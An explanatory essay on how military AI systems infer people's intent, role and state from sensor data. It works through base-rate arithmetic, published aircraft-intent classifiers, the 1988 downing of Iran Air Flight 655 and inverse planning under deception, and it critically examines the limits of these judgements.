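# How AI systems interpret human behaviour in military decisions, and what happens when they are wrong

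## What machines are asked to judge about people in war

Armed forces use software to help judge people. A program in an air-defence centre marks an approaching aircraft as a probable attacker. Intelligence staff rank a city's inhabitants by how closely their phone records resemble those of known fighters, and cockpit sensors estimate whether a pilot is too tired to fly well. Commanders want to know about a person's intentions, allegiance or fatigue, but the software can measure only what the person does.

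The software detects patterns, such as a speed and heading, a series of calls, an arrangement of pixels or a heart rate. The data do not contain the pilot's purpose, the caller's allegiance or the crew member's state of mind. The software has to infer these by assuming that people who produce a given pattern usually have a particular purpose, role or state of mind. A machine reading is the output of such an inference about a person's intent, role, action or mental state. It may be right often enough to be useful, but sensors that work well do not ensure that it is right.

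*The Machine Got it Wrong?*, a 2024 Just Security essay, gives an example of such an assumption. In older systems, a programmer writes it as a rule that anything flying towards you at more than 300 knots is a possible threat and gets a red cursor. In a system that learns from data, developers instead supply past examples, each labelled with the answer that counts as correct, and training picks up whatever features go with each label. If enough of the examples labelled "incoming threat" were fast and inbound, the system will probably give the same label to the next fast, inbound object. Airliners also fly faster than 300 knots, sometimes towards military bases, so both kinds of system will put red cursors on some of them. The person at the screen has to know that and allow for it.

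### Intent, membership, action and operator state

The red cursor is a judgement about intent, or what somebody is about to do. Engineers call this task intent recognition, which means assigning a purpose such as attack or reconnaissance to observed behaviour. The evidence is always past behaviour, and the pilot may still change course or receive new orders.

Membership or role concerns what a person is over months or years, regardless of what they are doing at the moment. In Gaza, according to reporting cited by Just Security, frequently changing phone numbers can count, along with other indicators, towards classifying someone as a combatant. Civilians there also change numbers often, because they lose their phones or military operations cut off their service. Israel's Lavender, the best-known system of this type, scores individuals from such data.

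Some systems judge what people are doing now, in front of the sensor. For example, a drone on a routine patrol may film people digging beside a road at night, and the software has to judge whether they are planting a bomb. They could be a road crew, since crews in some hot countries work at night, when it is cooler. The usual example of an error is a system labelling a child with a stick as an adult with a gun.

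Militaries can also use these methods on their own side to assess operator state. An operator is a member of the armed forces who uses, supervises or is assisted by the system. The system may use an eye tracker or heart monitor to judge whether a drone operator is overloaded, drowsy or confused about what the aircraft is doing. It might then hold back a message or warn a supervisor. Unlike an enemy pilot, the operator can answer questions afterwards.

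In practice, each judgement builds on the one before. "That man is digging" describes an action, "he is planting a bomb" adds a purpose, and "he is an insurgent" adds a membership, all from the same image. If the software is right nine times in ten that a man is digging, and one in five night diggers on that road is planting a bomb, an alert for a bomb-planter will be right less than one time in five. A better image would help little, because most of the error comes from inferring the man's purpose from the visible act.

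### The targeting process

Commanders mostly receive interpretations of the enemy through targeting. NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, describes targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching the appropriate response to them. A target may be a facility, a piece of equipment, an organisation, a virtual entity or an individual. Calling something a target does not authorise an attack, and the doctrine requires a legal assessment before any engagement.

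Armed forces divide targeting into phases in different ways; a student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff has six. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, condenses several published doctrines into four. Commanders first set an aim, for instance to stop rocket fire from a certain town. Staff then look for people and objects whose loss would serve that aim, draw up a list and choose a means of attack. In the execution phase, a unit finds the person or object and attacks. For targets that turn up during an operation, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) divides this phase into find, fix, track, target and engage. Afterwards, analysts assess whether the attack worked. The phases overlap and staff may return to earlier ones, so a decision to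 use force can begin well before anyone has the target in view.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends, ranks or warns, but formally leaves the decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees. Current ones draw on much more. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite, radar, acoustic and shipping data with social-media posts, and alerts users when conditions they have set are met. A narrower product from the company Primer scans intercepted radio speech for Russian words, names and weapons, translates it and summarises it in bullet points. The two can go wrong in different ways. For example, a speech system trained on little of a dialect may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious.

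Blanchard and Bruun think software does not yet meaningfully support the setting of aims, and they place most present and near-future uses in later stages. When staff are building the target list, a system can nominate a person because their daily movements and contacts correlate with those of existing suspects. During the operation, it can track a chosen person; Israel's "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a target reaches a particular place. After the strike, it can help estimate the damage. The United States is using decision-support systems to get information to commanders faster in its war against Iran, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experimental study of military cadets and the public.

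Mistakes can occur at several steps in this process. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. Roughly, the first establishes which kinds of people an attacker may lawfully strike, the second whether a given individual is one of them, and the third whether the person now in view is that individual. A system that tracks a man by his phone could correctly classify him as a fighter and still direct a missile at his brother, who has borrowed the phone.

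Under the rule of distinction in international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, parties must distinguish civilians from combatants and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Fighters gain protection when they surrender, are captured, or are too wounded or sick to fight. Attackers must also take precautions and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI.

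### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It is used only in the execution phase, where it carries out a general decision that people made earlier, such as which types of object to strike. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. A decision-support system leaves the particular decision to a person. Blanchard and Bruun point out that if an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

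That human step is a safeguard only if the person is able to disagree with the machine, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it, makes disagreement less likely. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens human judgement, when it may weaken it. A ranking also influences a decision in advance, because it determines which people the staff look at and which they never get to.

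The same weapon can operate with or without a human deciding whether to fire. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator makes that decision, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages the selected target by itself. Public information does not always establish how far humans took part in an individual attack, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

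States have argued over the definition of autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A draft from its group of governmental experts, the *Rolling Text* (2025), covered systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator had set the target's parameters. In September 2026 the treaty's 128 member states agreed on a non-binding document, as Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Shortly before, the chair of the United Nations session stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. The chair added that a weapon still meets the definition when people choose the category of target but the system picks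 the objects within it. An officer who enters "armed men in this district" and does nothing more therefore leaves the judgement about each man to the weapon. A conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, though Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that it gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

### Counting right and wrong readings

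The usefulness of a system's judgment about a person depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse. For example, a system might screen 100 men at a checkpoint, 10 of whom belong to an armed group.

| | System flags him | System does not flag him | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not a member | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the population that has the trait, here 10 per cent. Nine men are false positives, meaning that they are flagged but do not have the trait. Precision is the share of flagged men who are members, 8 out of 17, or 47 per cent. Recall is the share of members whom the system finds, 8 out of 10. A commander afraid of missing an attacker will care most about recall, but an innocent man in the queue has more reason to care about precision.

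The system is right about 89 of the 100 men, but a system that never flagged anybody would be right about 90. Overall accuracy is close to useless when the trait is rare. The same is true of a military's assurance that some combination of people and machines is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a hypothetical example from Just Security.

Bayes' rule connects these figures. It gives the probability that a man is a member once the system has flagged him:

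P(member, given a flag) = P(flag, given a member) × P(member) ÷ P(flag)

At the checkpoint, where 10 per cent of the men are members, the system flags 80 per cent of members and 10 per cent of everyone else. The chance that it flags a man picked at random is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.17. By the rule, the chance that a flagged man is a member is 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.17, or about 47 per cent, as shown in the table.

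In a town where one man in 100 is a member, the same system would flag 8 of the 10 members among 1,000 men and 99 of the 990 others, so its precision would drop to about 7 per cent. To reach 90 per cent precision there while still finding eight members in ten, it would have to flag fewer than one non-member in a thousand, instead of one in ten. A test result from one population is therefore a poor guide to performance in another until somebody has estimated the base rate there, and in a war that estimate may itself be a guess.

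Many systems output a probability instead of a flag. A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the statements prove true. Of all the men to whom it assigns a 70 per cent chance of membership, for example, about 70 in every 100 should be members. Moving a system from the checkpoint to the town also makes its calibration worse. If it learned at the checkpoint to give a flagged man a 47 per cent chance of membership, it would still do so in the town, where the right figure is 7 per cent.

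### Why correct labels are scarce

The table depends on somebody knowing who the ten members are, but for most judgements about an enemy, nobody has that kind of knowledge. A dead man cannot explain why he was digging, and the place where he died may be under enemy control. The assessment phase of targeting does not provide the missing information, because it is mainly for checking whether the attack had the intended effect. Analysts can confirm from the air that a missile destroyed a car without learning anything about where the driver was going.

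Acting on a judgement of intent can also destroy the evidence needed to check it. If a ship's crew shoots down an approaching aircraft, no one will see whether it would have attacked. If the crew holds fire and the aircraft turns away, it may have been harmless or on reconnaissance, or its pilot may have abandoned an attack. Investigators are also more likely to examine cases where someone acted than cases the system did not flag. At the checkpoint, follow-up interviews with the 17 flagged men would give some idea of the system's precision, but its recall would remain unknown unless someone also investigated the 83 who walked through.

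*AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington policy institute, calls data on human behaviour particularly hard to use well, because analysts can observe behaviour only indirectly and because it varies between populations. Data about combat are also limited, and sensor placement and deliberate deception skew them. Objects are easier to judge than behaviour. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace advertises an anti-tank missile whose software learned from more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is less than ten hours of footage at cinema speed and doubt that it is enough. Still, a person who looks at one of those frames can usually tell whether it shows a tank, while no one can tell from it what the driver intended.

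Developers therefore use substitutes. The most common is probably an analyst's earlier judgement, with the people whom intelligence staff already regard as members serving as the examples of membership. A system trained on such a list learns to reproduce the staff's opinions, including their mistakes, and a high score against the same list measures agreement with the staff. Military exercises provide more reliable labels, because the organisers wrote the orders and know which pilot was told to attack. But the pilots are colleagues following a script, and they know that nobody will shoot back.

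## Judging hostile intent from how an aircraft moves

Fighter pilots and air-defence crews often have to judge an aircraft they cannot see. They have its track, the series of positions, speeds and headings that a radar records as it follows the aircraft. Engineers have tried for at least two decades to infer a pilot's purpose from such tracks, first with hand-written rules and templates and later with neural networks.

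*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes one of the newest systems. It would run on board a fighter and assess one other aircraft at a time. It first identifies the type of aircraft the radar is tracking, then classifies that aircraft as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. India's Aeronautical Development Agency paid for the work and advised on how different aircraft behave. The paper sets out nearly every step, so a reader can see where the system infers intent from movement.

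### Working out the type

The first stage uses nine measurements, taken 50 times a second: velocity and acceleration in each of three directions, altitude, rate of turn, and radar cross-section (how strongly the aircraft reflects radar). The software cuts the track into one-second pieces and classifies each piece as it arrives, because a pilot in combat cannot wait for the whole flight. Three classifiers, programs that sort inputs into fixed categories, process every piece. Two of them use summary statistics, such as the average of each measurement, and the third is a neural network that takes the 50 readings in order. Each classifier divides its confidence score among eight types: air-to-air missile, bomber, multi-role fighter, military helicopter, small unmanned aircraft, airliner, civilian helicopter and small civilian aircraft.

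Individually, the classifiers identified the correct type for 74 to 81 per cent of the pieces. Combining them and carrying the result forward from one second to the next raised this to 88 per cent. The system correctly identified more than 95 per cent of missiles and small drones from the first second, but took two to ten seconds to settle on an answer for airliners and military helicopters.

Bhutia and colleagues simulated all of these flights because real combat tracks are secret or do not exist. They generated 500 flights of 20 seconds for each type of aircraft, using a program that searched for trajectories within set limits on altitude, speed, climb, turn and acceleration. Some of the limits are strange. Bombers and airliners have the same speed range, 75 to 105 metres per second (roughly 145 to 205 knots), which is how fast an airliner flies when taking off or landing. Military helicopters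 may reach 250 metres per second, far faster than any real one. The system had particular trouble telling bombers from airliners, which must be partly because the generator made them so alike.

### When the classifiers disagree

A pilot who mistakes a bomber for an airliner may be killed, and one who makes the opposite mistake may kill a few hundred passengers. The designers therefore wanted the system to represent uncertainty between the two. They used Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of handling evidence that can assign belief to a group of possibilities, such as "bomber or airliner", as well as to a single one. Each classifier must also assign some belief to "unknown", in proportion to how often it was wrong in testing.

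Suppose the first classifier gives 0.6 to bomber, 0.3 to airliner and 0.1 to unknown, while the second gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. To combine them, the software multiplies each belief of the first by each belief of the second and assigns the product to whatever the two have in common. "Unknown" is compatible with everything, so it supports whatever the other classifier favours:

Bomber: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.20

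Airliner: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31

Unknown: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

These add up to only 0.52. The rest comes from the cases where one classifier backs a bomber and the other an airliner, which cannot both be true:

Conflict: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48

The methods treat this 0.48 differently. Dempster's rule, the standard one, discards it and divides everything else by 0.52 so the total is 1 again. Yager's rule, an earlier alternative to Dempster's, adds it to "unknown". Bhutia and colleagues assign it to "bomber or airliner".

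| | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule | Bhutia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Airliner | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Bomber or airliner | – | – | 0.48 |
| Unknown | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Under Dempster's rule the pilot sees a probable airliner, with no sign that nearly half of the evidence was contradictory. Yager's rule preserves the doubt but spreads it over all eight types, including missiles and helicopters that neither classifier suggested. The third column is the most useful, since it tells the pilot what the doubt is about. (The example leaves out an earlier step in the paper, which moves some of each classifier's belief into the joint category before combining. With that step, "bomber or airliner" would get about 0.43 and still come first.)

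With the new rule, the system misclassified 251 one-second segments of bomber flights, down from 475. Overall accuracy rose from 85 per cent with Dempster's rule to 88 per cent. Some of this gain probably comes from easier marking, because an answer counts as correct if the category with the most belief includes the true type, so "bomber or airliner" is correct for either aircraft.

The designers also had to decide in advance which uncertainties the system could represent. They created two joint categories, one for bombers and airliners and one for military and civilian helicopters, because the classifiers confused those pairs in the generated data. No joint category covers a disagreement between "fighter" and "airliner", and the software appears to discard that conflict and rescale the remaining values, much as Dempster's rule would.

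### Where hostility comes in

The second stage uses the other aircraft's position and direction, described by the range (the distance between the two aircraft) and three angles. The attacker deviation angle is the angle between the other aircraft's direction of flight and a straight line from it to the ownship, so it is zero when the other aircraft is pointing directly at the ownship. The aspect angle shows whether the other aircraft is ahead or behind, and the off angle is the difference between the two aircraft's directions of flight.

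The software uses these to check three rules from the manoeuvres that fighter pilots learn for close combat. The range must be shrinking. The other aircraft must point towards the ownship, within a limit that depends on the aspect angle. If it is behind the ownship, it must also be flying in broadly the same direction, as a pursuer would. The software classifies an aircraft that satisfies the rules as attacking.

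The software then sorts the possible types into three threat levels. Level I contains bombers, missiles and fighters. Level II contains small drones, military helicopters, both joint categories and "unknown". Level III contains the three civilian types. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, receives the belief in each level and the share of each second for which each rule held. The designers defined the answers it should learn as follows.

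| | Attacking | Not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Level I | Hostile | Suspicious |
| Level II | Hostile or suspicious | Non-hostile |
| Level III | Suspicious | Non-hostile |

The designers treated an aircraft's type and heading as evidence of purpose and labelled each combination with the name of a purpose, although nothing in this table records what the pilot wants. A fighter can never be classed as non-hostile, even when it is flying home, and an airliner becomes suspicious if its route happens to lead towards the ownship. The inputs also lack an identification signal, so some other system would presumably have to remove friendly fighters first, or a wingman rejoining the formation could count as hostile.

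The middle row has a further problem, because an attacking aircraft of level II fits the definitions of both "hostile" and "suspicious". That row includes "bomber or airliner", so although the first stage is designed to preserve uncertainty about the aircraft's type, the second may still label the aircraft "hostile" if it is coming closer.

The decision tree got the intent right in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 88 per cent for type. Accuracy is higher for intent because many mistakes about type, such as taking a fighter for a bomber, do not change the intent level. Both of those aircraft are at level I.

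An aircraft's purpose can change during a flight, so the designers also altered how the system combines evidence over time. If the latest second of evidence conflicts strongly with the accumulated result, the software discards the history and starts again. Ordinary Dempster combination over time had lowered accuracy to 85 per cent, because early evidence outweighed what the aircraft did later. Restarting brought accuracy back to 93 per cent, the same as the decision tree achieved without memory. The memory leads the system to assign more belief to its answers as the seconds pass, without improving accuracy over the decision tree. A pilot should not give this added confidence much weight, because Dempster's rule treats each second as independent evidence. One second of a flight closely resembles the next, so belief can rise a long way on very little new information.

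Poor data also reduced the system's accuracy more on intent than on type. With random noise at half the scale of the measurements, accuracy on intent fell by twelve points, to 81 per cent, and accuracy on type fell by about five, to 82 per cent. The designers acknowledge two larger gaps: the system assumes a single opponent and does not model deception.

### An earlier system with seven intents

Much of the earlier work on this approach is Chinese. *A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets* (Teng, Song and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by researchers at China's Air Force Engineering University, describes a neural network designed to distinguish seven intents in close combat between drones: attack, feint, penetration of defences, surveillance, reconnaissance, electronic jamming and retreat. The network took in 16 features at each of 12 time steps half a second apart.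 Besides speed, height and angles, the features included the current manoeuvre, whether the enemy's radars and jammers were on, and a score for each aircraft's fighting ability.

A combat simulator generated 10,000 samples, 2,000 of them for testing. A computer labelled them according to rules, and experts corrected the ambiguous ones. The network's output matched the labels 90.5 per cent of the time. That figure slightly overstates the network's accuracy, because it is the best test result from 200 rounds of training.

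Most of the errors were confusions between surveillance and reconnaissance, or between feint and attack. The second confusion is hardly surprising, because a pilot who feints is trying to fly like an attacker, and the difference is in what the pilot intends to do next.

Teng and colleagues also tried to identify intent earlier. A second network forecast the features for the next half-second, and the first network used that forecast as its twelfth observation. Accuracy was 89.7 per cent. It fell to about 70 per cent when they forecast two steps, or one second, because errors in the first forecast carried into the second. Even the more accurate version gains only half a second, and it extrapolates the flight path without adding any information about the plan behind it.

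With the one-step forecast, 82 per cent of the network's attack warnings were right, and it identified 91 per cent of attacks. But attacks made up 18 per cent of the data, and every other sample was also an enemy aircraft on a military task. If only one aircraft in 100 were attacking and the network mislabelled the others at the same rate, fewer than one in five of its attack warnings would be right. The data contained no airliners, so the rate of false alarms among them is unknown.

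### What the scores measure

In both studies, the labels used to score the system came from the same kind of reasoning as the system. Bhutia and colleagues used their geometric rules to decide which seconds of flight to label as attacking, then gave the decision tree the results of those rules as inputs. The tree's task was to reproduce the labels from the information used to create them, and it did so 93 per cent of the time. No one in the simulated bomber intended anything, so this score cannot measure how well the tree detects intent.

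The labels used by Teng and colleagues contain more expert judgement, but a high score against them still measures agreement with the experts, just as a high score against an analyst's list of suspected fighters measures agreement with the analyst. The researchers assume that aircraft penetrating defences at high altitude fly at 10 to 11 kilometres, where airliners also cruise.

These scores do show that the software can apply a complicated definition quickly and consistently, which a tired crew may not. But testing whether the definition identifies people who intend to attack requires data from outside the system that produced the labels.

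A harder test uses kinds of flight that the system was not trained on. In *AeroIntent*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026) simulated 990 drone flights with 22 programs, each of which carries out one of five intents (transit, reconnaissance, probing, strike or escape) in its own way. For every intent, they kept all the flights from one program out of training and tested on those. Each flight is labelled with the objective of the program that flew the drone, so a classifier cannot simply be given the rule that produced the label.

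The best system that used only the track, which Chen and colleagues adapted from another 2021 design by Teng, scored 67.9 per cent overall. Their own system, which added a camera image and a language model, scored 71.6 per cent. The track-only system recognised 89 per cent of strikes but only 3 per cent of probing flights, which test a boundary without committing to an impact. The newer system recognised 94 per cent of strikes and 24 per cent of probing flights. A system that catches nearly every strike but misses most probes may be acceptable to a commander who fears surprise, but probably not to the operator of a drone that was going to turn back.

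Performance also depended on how much of the flight the radar had recorded. Chen and colleagues measured performance with a score that combines precision and recall, averaged over the five intents. Their system scored 70 on complete flights, 60 when a radar gap removed 40 per cent of the recording, and 44 when only the first quarter was available, even though a warning would be most useful early in the flight.

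The systems are nearly impossible to compare. According to Bhutia and colleagues, earlier studies of military intent shared no public benchmark, a common set of data and scoring rules on which anyone can test a system. Each team built its own simulated battles, chose its own features and defined intent in its own way. *KGTLIR* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) reports 98.48 per cent accuracy with another method that combines evidence. That system may be better than the one with 90.5 per cent, or it may have had an easier test. *Attention-Enhanced Contrastive BiLSTM for UAV Intention Recognition Under Information Uncertainty* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used nine features, while Teng's team used 16. When Chen and colleagues adapted that design to their own data, it scored 50 per cent, though the original may perform better than the adaptation.

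AeroIntent, a public dataset, starts to address the shortage of data for small drones near buildings, but it does not cover fighters or airliners. *An air target intention data extension and recognition model* uses a generative model to produce more artificial examples, which adds data but no real pilots. *AI Enabled Maneuver Identification via the Maneuver Identification Challenge* (2022) does offer recordings of people flying, from thousands of flight simulator sessions by students and instructors. Two non-experts sorted the trajectories into good and bad, and pilots checked a sample. These labels describe how well someone flew, but not why they flew that way.

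No one seems to have published a test of such a classifier on tracks from real engagements. Some real engagements do have detailed public records, however, and in the best known of them, people misread accurate radar data.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iranian fighters used the same airfield, and the ship's crew had been warned of a possible attack that weekend. They mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

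The ship's combat system, Aegis, which links radar, displays and missiles, had kept a second-by-second record of the data it received. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team could therefore compare that record with what the crew said they had seen. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains both.

| | Aegis recording | Crew's account |
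|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet at impact | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 383 knots | About 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, as well as a Mode III code |
| Type of aircraft | None given | F-14 |

The error probably began with an identification signal. Aircraft carry a transponder that answers an electronic query with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II, and the crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used code 1100. An operator selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. His device kept querying the area around the airfield while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply he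 saw. He announced an F-14, and another crew member put that label on the large screen. Aegis itself never attached a Mode II code to the track.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The officer's assistant who made most of them had a display that showed the aircraft climbing. Fogarty thought he might have misread it, or called out the shrinking range, which others mistook for a falling altitude. A medical team that the Navy sent to advise the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which somebody already convinced of one explanation unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. One crew member's memory of 7,800 feet came from the airliner's actual height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

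The displays made the mistake harder to catch. The captain and senior officers followed the battle on large screens that could not show current altitude. Smaller readouts showed it, but the captain did not normally use his. He was busy with the gunboats and relied on his air-warfare officer, who passed on the reports of a descent without checking the readout on his own console. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the possible threat.

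Some of the other evidence was accurate but ambiguous. The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings, which the crew took as a hostile sign. Fogarty concluded that the airline pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, because he was climbing after takeoff and talking to air traffic controllers. The airliner was also about three miles from the centre of its air corridor. The ship's captain thought this unusual for a commercial flight, but the corridor was 20 miles wide.

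The captain of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. He considered how close it would come to his ship, how little an F-14 could do to a ship, the lack of any radar signal from it, and what earlier flights had done. He had the advantage that the aircraft was not heading for him and nobody was shooting at his ship.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the misreadings mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that without the F-14 label the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and that a climbing aircraft at that range could still have attacked. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial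 Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* (1988) reported that Crowe himself had earlier told the public, wrongly, that the aircraft was diving and outside its corridor. But his argument has some force, because the correct data showed an aircraft from an airfield shared with the military approaching a ship in combat, and could not rule out a suicide attack.

Bhutia and colleagues wrote their rules for encounters between aircraft, but applying them to Flight 655 shows how much the result would depend on the aircraft's type. Flight 655 was getting closer and pointing roughly at the ship. The rules class an airliner doing that as suspicious and a fighter doing it as hostile, so the crew's first mistake would be enough to change the result. The climb would make no direct difference, since none of the three rules uses it. It is also unclear whether the first stage would have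 recognised the Airbus as an airliner. It was flying at 383 knots, or 197 metres per second, which is nearly twice the top speed of an airliner in the generated data. Only the fighter and the two helicopters have speed ranges that include 197 metres per second.

Aegis did not identify aircraft types in 1988, and Crowe stressed that this remained a matter for human judgement. Fogarty recommended sending Iran a message stating that neither the US Navy nor any other was "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight". Under his proposal, American forces would presume that aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran were harmless only if they flew above 25,000 feet, with a separate procedure for small aircraft and helicopters. Flight 655 had been cleared to climb to 14,000 feet, below that threshold. Crist rejected the recommendation because talks were already under way through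 the international civil aviation body.

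## Inferring goals from actions when the other side may deceive

Programs trained on flight tracks learn which movements go with which label. Inverse planning software instead starts with a list of goals a person might have, works out what a sensible person with each goal would do, and compares those predictions with what the person did. Cognitive scientists use the same idea to explain theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) calls inverse planning a standard model of that ability.

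The calculation is Bayes' rule, with goals in place of group membership:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The software calculates the right-hand side for every goal on the list, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. P(goal) is the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the actions. P(actions | goal) is the probability that somebody with that goal would act this way. This is the hardest part to estimate, because no one has data on how often enemy pilots with a given aim turn left. *AutoToM* (2025) explains that the method fills this gap by assuming that people act rationally, given what they want and believe.

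Perfect rationality would be too strict, since one odd turn would rule a goal out for good. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a common softer version:

P(action | goal) = exp(−β × cost of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all available actions

The cost of an action is the cost of the best plan that starts with that action and reaches the goal. β sets how reliably people choose the lowest-cost plan.

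Suppose a truck reaches a fork where the north road is 2 minutes faster to a bridge and the south road is 2 minutes faster to a market. Before the driver turns, both destinations are equally likely. The driver then turns north. If β is 1 per minute, 88 per cent of drivers going to the bridge would turn north, but only 12 per cent of those going to the market, so the probability that the driver is going to the bridge rises from 50 to 88 per cent. If β is 0.1 per minute, the figures are 55 and 45 per cent, and the probability rises only to 55 per cent. The turn is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from β, the assumption about how carefully drivers choose roads.

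The full method infers beliefs together with goals. A driver who thinks the north road is mined will take the south road to the bridge, so the software has to compare combinations of destination and belief. It cannot tell from a single turn which combination is correct.

### Recovering what someone values

Inverse planning usually chooses from a list of goals. Inverse reinforcement learning is more general and estimates how much a person values different outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer assigns numerical rewards to outcomes, and the software learns to act in ways that maximise its total reward. The inverse method starts with observed behaviour and searches for a reward that would make it sensible.

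In *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shinde and Doshi (2025) applied inverse reinforcement learning to people who break into computers. They used a computer's logs to reconstruct how an intruder got in, downloaded tools, gained higher privileges, copied data and deleted traces. They described the intruder's reward as a weighted sum of six features, including impact, evasion and time spent inside. The algorithm looked for the weights that best explained the recorded actions. A large weight on evasion would suggest that the intruder cares more about staying hidden than about doing damage.

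The logs came from real attacks, but the attackers' true preferences are usually unknown in such cases, so Shinde and Doshi ran two versions of the method and checked whether they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both versions assumed that the intruder was an expert decision-maker, so they would share any mistake this assumption caused.

Armed forces are interested in these methods, but most need large batches of recorded behaviour, which makes them too slow to use during a fight. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) present one that updates its estimate of the adversary's goals as observations arrive. In February 2025, the US military's research agency, DARPA, sought proposals for an "algorithmic theory of mind" that would model what an adversary believes, which risks and rewards matter to it, and what it will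 do next (DARPA, 2025). The programme, Kallisti, is meant to help national security officials deter or encourage actions by adversaries, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* (2025).

### An attacker who imitates a harmless flight

All of this assumes that people act for their goals without caring who is watching. An attacker who knows about the radar does care.

Suppose that one in five aircraft approaching a base is attacking and the rest are in transit. In past data, 10 per cent of attackers flew straight, and so did 60 per cent of aircraft in transit. The radar now shows an aircraft flying straight:

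Attack: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

Transit: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

P(attack | straight) = 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.48) = 0.04

The probability of attack has dropped from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, so the crew can relax a little, unless attackers have learned to imitate aircraft in transit. In that case, the 0.1 probability that an attacker would fly this way is out of date.

| Share of attackers who imitate transit | P(straight, given attack) | P(attack, given straight) |
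|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Half | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If all attackers imitate transit, straight flight is equally common in both groups and provides no information. The probability of attack is still 20 per cent, so a crew that reads 4 per cent is falsely reassured. If attackers overdo the imitation and always fly straight, straight flight becomes mild evidence of attack and the probability rises to 29 per cent.

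The crew calculated correctly, but from a wrong estimate of how attackers behave. That estimate probably came from flights whose pilots had no reason to hide. Feints exploit the same weakness in the other direction, by imitating attacks, and Teng's network often confused them with real ones.

An attacker imitating an aircraft in transit must at some point do something that such an aircraft would not. A skilled attacker delays that moment until the defender has little time left to respond.

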